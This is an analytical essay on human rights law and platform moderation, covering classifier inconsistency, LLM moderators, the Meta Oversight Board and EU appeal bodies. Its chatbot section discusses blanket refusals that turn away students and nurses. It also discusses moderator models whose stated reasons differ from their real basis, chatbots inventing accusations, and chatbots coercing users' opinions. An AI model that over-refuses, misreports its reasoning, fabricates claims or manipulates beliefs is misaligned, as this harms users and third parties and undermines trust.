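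The 35 versions were about equally accurate overall, but at least two of them classified 34% of the texts in opposite ways. The figure was 24% for a second classifier, which the researchers retrained 20 times, keeping 16 versions. Results sometimes conflicted even for sentences on which human annotators had been unanimous. For the second classifier, conflicting results were more than twice as common for racist speech as for speech attacking women or men.

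Gomez and colleagues overstate the problem when they compare the first result to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. One dissenting version out of 35 is enough to make a text count as disputed, and two versions picked at random disagreed on only about 8% of texts. When the versions split, on average about 86% of them gave the same answer. The researchers also chose difficult texts, so the versions would probably disagree less on everyday posts.

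The legal point holds even with smaller numbers. A restriction on speech must follow from a rule that people can know in advance, and users cannot know which random seed a company's engineers happened to use. The usual safeguards do not reveal this problem, because an audit of one version's error rate cannot show that an equally accurate version would have removed different posts. A majority vote among several versions would make decisions more consistent, but the majority could still be wrong.

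### Language models as moderators

Those classifiers are older technology, and platforms have since begun to use large language models. Wisniak (2025) examined this change in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* for ECNL, a European civic freedoms organisation. According to ECNL, platforms use the models to remove content, detect suspicious behaviour and notify users. It knew of no systematic assessment of how this affects human rights, although Kaye had asked for such assessments seven years earlier.

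Language models weaken the argument that individual review costs too much. A company could have a model reconsider each of Facebook's 35.7 million removals against the written policy and give a reason for each decision. This would provide something like the individual determination that Llansó wants, but not an independent arbiter, because the company chooses the model, writes its instructions and can replace it. The model's stated reason may also differ from what actually produced the decision.

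EFF, an American digital rights group, thinks AI models could become more precise and reduce excessive removal, but says this is still undecided. In a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed annual meeting, a speaker presenting ECNL's research called concentration of power one of the most pressing problems (IGF's *Generative AI and LLMs in Content Moderation Rights and Risks*). Concentration also matters for the systemic view because, if many platforms rely on the same model, a user it misjudges on one platform will probably meet the same error on the others.

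### Who bears the errors

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, use moderation to show what human rights can add to the design of AI. They begin by listing the people whose rights are at stake: those who write posts, those the posts address, the wider audience, those the posts mention, and the moderators. The platform's owners have an interest in the outcome, but their human rights are not at risk.

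When a filter wrongly removes a post, it affects the writer's freedom of expression and the audience's right to receive information. A harmful post that the filter misses may threaten the safety or reputation of someone who has never used the platform. Sending doubtful posts to human reviewers protects some of these people but exposes the reviewers to distressing material, which affects their right to decent working conditions. Reviewers also tend to defer to the software's judgment, so they correct fewer errors than a company might expect.

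Bias in moderation tools can harm different groups in different ways. Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, gave "I am a deaf person" a toxicity score of 0.44 and "I am a person" only 0.08. Disabled people are more likely to write about disability, so a filter based on these scores would restrict their speech and also make disability less visible to everyone else. The same tool scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" higher than "I hate Rihanna", but that difference mainly affects people who write about Justin Timberlake, whom discrimination law does not usually protect as a group.

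Non-discrimination is the part of human rights law most useful to the systemic view. Suppose a tenth of the innocent posts in the filter example use a minority dialect, and those posts account for half of the strict filter's 20,000 wrongful removals. The filter would then remove about one in ten innocent posts in that dialect and about one in 89 of the others. The company would need a strong justification for that gap, even if the total number of errors were acceptable. But Prabhakaran and colleagues do not offer a formula for weighing one group's rights against another's, and they say their example is not a blueprint.

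### When a chatbot refuses or writes

A chatbot's refusal of a request may affect the user's right to seek and receive information, even though it removes nobody's post. But that right does not normally oblige a private company to write whatever a user asks for. Douek's uncertainty about how far companies may shape their own services therefore applies even more strongly to chatbots.

AI developers face almost the same choice between errors as platforms that moderate posts. A chatbot that refuses every question about poisons will turn away some poisoners and many more students, nurses and worried parents. The developer can publish its rules, measure wrongful refusals and check whether they fall more heavily on some groups. Appeals against individual refusals are less useful, because there is no post to restore and the user can rephrase the question or ask another chatbot. Appeals matter much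 more if the company suspends the user's account.

A company's responsibility for harmful text is easier to establish when its chatbot wrote the text than when a user posted it on the company's platform. Under the Guiding Principles, businesses should avoid causing or contributing to harm. A platform may contribute to harm by hosting a user's false accusation, but a company comes closer to causing it when its chatbot invents the accusation. The accused person still needs a remedy, even if they have never used the chatbot.

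Prabhakaran and colleagues also discuss four general objections to basing AI ethics on human rights. One, made by the historian Samuel Moyn and various Marxist scholars, is that rights neglect collective goods and the distribution of wealth. They largely concede this and call respect for human rights necessary but not sufficient. The objection is strong in the case of chatbots. If millions of people receive the same slightly slanted summary of a political dispute, public debate may suffer even though none of them has an individual complaint.

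Two of the other objections are that moral norms differ between cultures and that human rights are a Western imposition. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that people around the world have claimed these rights, including in anti-colonial movements, and that societies can build on them in their own ways. This argument supports the basic rights better than it supports any particular list of refusals. A developer that applies one list worldwide still decides for every country what is too offensive to write. The fourth objection, that human rights leave out animals and other non-human life, matters little for moderation but would matter more for AI governance broadly.

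Chatbots also raise the question of whether AI can interfere with freedom of opinion, which the dispute over moderation has mostly avoided. The three-part test applies only to expression, and the Covenant allows no restriction on holding opinions. The Human Rights Committee has read this as a protection against undue coercion in forming beliefs. Kaye asked in 2018 whether search engines and news feeds could interfere with the freedom to hold opinions by deciding what people see, and found almost no case law on the question. A chatbot that argues with its users and adapts to each of them is more likely to interfere with freedom of opinion. No legitimate aim could justify such interference, so whether a chatbot's influence is permissible would depend on whether it counts as persuasion or coercion.

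## Does human rights language restrain companies or serve them?

A company risks little by adopting a human rights standard, because nobody can enforce it, it permits several answers in most hard cases, and outsiders see little of how a platform moderates. Refusing the standard would bring criticism from campaigners and UN experts. Douek therefore thinks it would be almost irrational for companies to refuse if they can carry on much as before. Using human rights language to gain approval without changing what the company does is co-optation.

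Critics call it bluewashing when companies win approval through association with the UN. They made that charge against the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme whose weak monitoring let members gain goodwill without costly changes. Douek also cites the Global Network Initiative, which began in 2008 after scandals over Yahoo's and Google's roles in human rights violations in China. The initiative's checks on its members did not reveal how much user data many of them were sharing with the US government. After Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it, EFF, a founding member, resigned in 2013.

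Company decisions could also influence the law. Kaye wanted platforms to publish something like case law, and Aswad foresaw that this could steadily produce new interpretations of the Covenant. Platforms make decisions constantly, while UN bodies develop the law slowly. There are early signs of such influence. Douek (2024) reports in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis+ carry the Oversight Board's decisions, and that Israel's Supreme Court has cited the Board as an example of the due process Meta offers. Neither example shows a court changing its reading of the Covenant because of a company, so this part of the argument is still a prediction.

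### What Facebook did with the language

Douek's main evidence comes from the human rights impact assessments that Facebook commissioned in developing countries. The four it had released when she wrote were together shorter and less thorough than its civil rights audit for the United States. Their recommendations were mostly ordinary precautions that a company should take before entering a volatile market. Facebook promised more staff and better language support, and pointed to projects already under way, such as limits on message forwarding in WhatsApp. It set no deadlines, and Douek found no follow-up.

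Length is a weak measure of an assessment's quality, and users in countries such as Sri Lanka needed staff who could read the local language. The lack of deadlines is more damaging, because nobody could hold Facebook to its promises without them.

Douek also cites a 2020 pilot study by Matthias Kettemann and Wolfgang Schulz on how Facebook makes its rules. Facebook said that it had grounded its community standards in human rights law, but the people writing the rules "were not observed to refer to concrete human rights norms". A pilot study cannot rule out that lawyers raised those norms elsewhere in the company, but this one suggests that they were not part of everyday drafting.

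Douek doubts that human rights law deserves the credit even when a company follows the three-part test. Many constitutional courts use a similar test, and many areas of law require clear, public rules with a legitimate purpose. She values this kind of reasoning wherever it comes from, but objects that a company may earn praise for respecting human rights when it has only published a rule and given a reason for it. She also fears that routine use of human rights language will weaken it for the occasions when a company needs it to resist a government.

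### Expertise, small reforms and the global South

Douek argues that the law constrains companies too little. In *Neutral Governance*, Brenda Dvoskin argues that advocates treat disputed political choices as questions for neutral experts, an objection that would hold even if the law gave precise answers. A ban on nudity, for instance, prevents people from posting intimate images of others without consent, but also removes images that people chose to share. Whether the ban is proportionate depends on how much a society values preventing the first and allowing the second, which expertise cannot settle.

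Dvoskin finds the same habit in arguments about state consent. Advocates say human rights law is legitimate because nearly every state has agreed to it. But when regional courts or democratic governments disagree with UN experts, the advocates usually side with the experts.

Dvoskin's best evidence is an Oversight Board decision on Facebook's ban on blackface, in a case about the Dutch character Black Pete. The Board said that a state could not impose such a ban, but allowed Facebook to do so. The Board approved of Facebook's consultation with more than 60 outside groups and experts, but relied on experts' findings of "objective harm" to justify the ban. In a case about a racial slur in South Africa, the Board treated consultation mainly as a way to learn what the word meant in context. Dvoskin concludes that the public helps to apply rules that a small group of experts has approved.

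This is a fair criticism of how the Board explains itself, but it is less clear who should decide instead. One purpose of rights is to protect minorities from majorities, and a vote of all Facebook's users might well have gone against the people blackface demeans. Dvoskin also accepts that human rights language can help outside groups be heard, though she thinks it mostly favours those who want stronger protection for speech.

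Barrie Sander is more sympathetic to the approach, but warns in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* that companies may use human rights language to win approval for small reforms while avoiding deeper changes to how they moderate. For example, a platform could send better notices and hear more appeals while still ranking posts to keep people scrolling. Sander describes this as a risk and does not document a case of it. He wants data protection, advertising, electoral and competition law to deal with problems that better moderation cannot solve. The European Union adopted its main platform law in 2022, after Facebook's commitment to human rights, so the language has not prevented structural reform everywhere.

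The Third World critique concerns whose experience shaped the standards and whose voices count when companies apply them. In *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation*, Ayalew (2024) draws on a school of legal scholarship that examines the colonial origins of international law. He argues that the dominant standards treat individuals as the main holders of rights, while the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also recognises the rights of peoples and the duties of individuals to their communities. Meta's human rights policy lists the Covenant and several other international texts but no African one. Under Aswad's proposal to set regional treaties aside, African treaties would be left out as a matter of principle.

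Ayalew's most practical complaint is that platforms do not publish their rules in most African languages, and that Facebook claimed to have more than 15,000 moderators without saying how many worked on each country. He wants companies to spend more on local languages, hire more diverse policy teams, and consider the effect of a post on a community as well as on its author.

Ayalew's demand for language support is hard to dispute, and the individualist standards he criticises already support it, since users cannot obey or challenge rules they cannot read. His case for communal duties is more contentious. Governments often justify censorship as protecting the community, and Ayalew acknowledges that the exact limits of his approach are broad.

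### The Oversight Board's record

The Oversight Board is the best test of the co-optation charge because Meta created it, pays for it through a trust, and agreed in advance to obey its rulings on individual posts. Meta put $130 million into the trust at the start and added $150 million in 2022. The Board checks Meta's decisions against the company's rules, values and human rights commitments. Its charter requires it to give particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression. Dvoskin noted in 2021 that the Board had found a legitimate aim behind every Facebook rule it had reviewed, so the legitimate-aim part of the three-part test had not ruled out any of them.

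A ruling also covers identical posts in a similar context, but Meta only has to consider and answer the Board's wider recommendations. Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, counted between twelve and sixteen decisions a year. The number has since grown, partly because the Board now issues short summary decisions. In 2026 the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* listed cases numbered up to at least 47. Facebook removes millions of posts every month, so the Board's influence depends mostly on its recommendations.

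Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), though a response may be a refusal. The only figure for implementation, 75% of more than 300 recommendations, comes from mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's five-year report. Even if the figure is right, it counts small and large changes equally. In late 2025 Meta was still tracking its work on a recommendation from a 2021 case about the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, and the Board had made similar recommendations in two later cases.

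Some changes have clearly helped users. Following the Board's guidance, Meta now notifies almost everyone whose post it restricts under local law after a formal government report. Employees who carry out the Board's decisions told Lawfare about hard-won reforms, including changes to cross-check, a programme that had given prominent users special treatment. Others in the company had at first resisted some of these reforms. The employees spoke at Meta's office and had reason to be proud of their work, but their account fits the argument that outside rulings strengthen the people inside a company who already want change.

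In a 2024 article, Douek accepts that the Board has won real independence and achieved reforms that activists had sought for years. She still calls its promise of legitimacy empty, for three reasons. The Board applies human rights law in a shallow way and has not explained how principles made for governments should change when a company uses them. It records whether Meta adopts its recommendations but not whether users are better off. It also tends to avoid the hardest questions. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but left the company to decide how long it should last.

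She compares the Board to courts under authoritarian governments, which may be fairly independent as long as they avoid the matters rulers care about most. Meta initially barred the Board from reviewing account suspensions, advertising and the amplification of posts. According to Helfer and Land, the Board also could not review Meta's decisions to comply with local law. This gap is important because human rights law gives its clearest answers about government censorship.

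Later events weaken parts of this criticism. The Board's Holocaust denial decision did answer a hard question, though in Meta's favour. According to the blog's account of the five-year report, Instagram posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (death to Khamenei) rose by 29% after the Board ruled on a post from the protests in Iran. That is better evidence of results than a count of recommendations, although the protests themselves may have caused some of the rise.

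The Board has also begun to review account bans, and in one of its first cases it raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026).

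On 20 October 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs publicly criticised Meta's handling of elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing the content. The criticism suggests that the Board does not exist only to flatter Meta, but a public statement, unlike a ruling on a post, does not bind the company.

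Helfer and Land are more hopeful than Douek. They point out that international human rights courts also began with limited powers, too many cases and a dependence on the states they judged, and they conclude that the Board could become a meaningful check on Meta. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the Board depends on the single company it judges, while an international court usually answers to many states and cannot easily be closed by one of them.

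### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its independent fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta had committed in 2021 to the UN Guiding Principles, which ask companies to assess how a major change would affect human rights before they make it.

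In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had assessed their effects on human rights. It called on the company to assess those effects. Khan's call that year for evidence of "backsliding" makes sense only because companies had already made commitments.

The standard did not bind Meta, which went ahead with its changes without anyone being able to stop it. It did give critics a way to judge the company, though it was much more useful for judging Meta's procedure than its new rules. Critics could show that Meta should have studied the consequences of dropping the old rules without having to prove that those rules were right. On the rules themselves, Meta could argue that allowing more offensive speech brought it closer to Article 19, which protects much of that speech from governments. Critics could answer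 that the changes exposed minorities to discrimination. Human rights law supports both arguments, so a company could use it to defend either the old rules or the new ones.

Meta did ask for advice later. According to Turner, the Board agreed in the second half of 2025 to advise on what Meta should consider when it extends Community Notes to other countries. By then Meta had chosen the system for the United States. In a report on its practices in Europe, updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) wrote that it was still evaluating those practices in light of the January announcements. The EU's requirement to assess risks gave Meta a reason for caution in Europe that it lacked in the United States. Political differences between the two places may also have mattered.

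### What would be lost without the language

The strongest defence of human rights language is that it helps companies refuse government demands. Besides Facebook's protest against the Thai order, Douek cites how several large platforms suspended responses to government requests for user data in Hong Kong in 2020, after a new security law restricted freedom of expression there. A company would struggle to invoke human rights law only in such emergencies, because a government could fairly ask why the company ignores that law when writing its own rules.

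Human rights language also helps campaigners. The American Civil Liberties Union, the International Commission of Jurists and a UN Special Rapporteur on minority issues have all sent comments to the Oversight Board. Dvoskin replies that groups missing from these debates usually lack power, and that a common language does not give them any. She is right that vocabulary alone is not enough, but a small organisation can more easily cite a promise Meta has made than persuade the company to accept a new principle.

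### Councils, participation and regulation

Douek proposes an outside institution that can challenge how platforms interpret human rights law. She sees some promise in social media councils, which Kaye also favoured, and suggests including representatives of governments with democratic mandates. These representatives would give the councils some of the public authority that companies and their appointees lack. She admits that the plan is undeveloped and that such a council might struggle to justify departing from the rulings of regional courts. Sander adds that nobody has settled whether councils should be national, regional or global. A global council would also have to decide which governments are democratic enough to join.

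The best evidence about outside review comes from Europe, where EU law lets users take disputes with platforms to certified independent bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove posts and 63% of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as harmful. People mostly bring cases they think they should win, so these figures are not the platforms' overall error rates. But they show that outside review can handle thousands of cases and often reaches a different answer. Platforms do not have to follow these bodies' decisions, so Meta's promise to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts is stronger in that respect.

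Wider participation would partly answer Dvoskin and Ayalew, but only if participants can change a rule as well as explain how it works locally. The blackface case is discouraging because the Board praised the consultation but based its decision on expert findings. Dvoskin saw more promise in a dialogue begun by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which invited experts and the public to help develop moderation standards outside the companies. Companies would also have to translate their rules and consultations, or the people Ayalew describes would still be left out.

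Regulation is the only one of these remedies that can make a duty binding, and it works best for duties about process. A law can require a company to assess a change before making it, explain its decisions and publish data, without telling it which opinions to allow. It can also produce information that voluntary commitments have not. Ayalew complained that Facebook did not say where its moderators worked, but Meta now publishes details of the staff who moderate content for Türkiye, including their language skills and training, and links them to its regulatory reports. Türkiye also uses its internet laws to order platforms to remove posts, which is why Khan wants regulators to be free of political influence.
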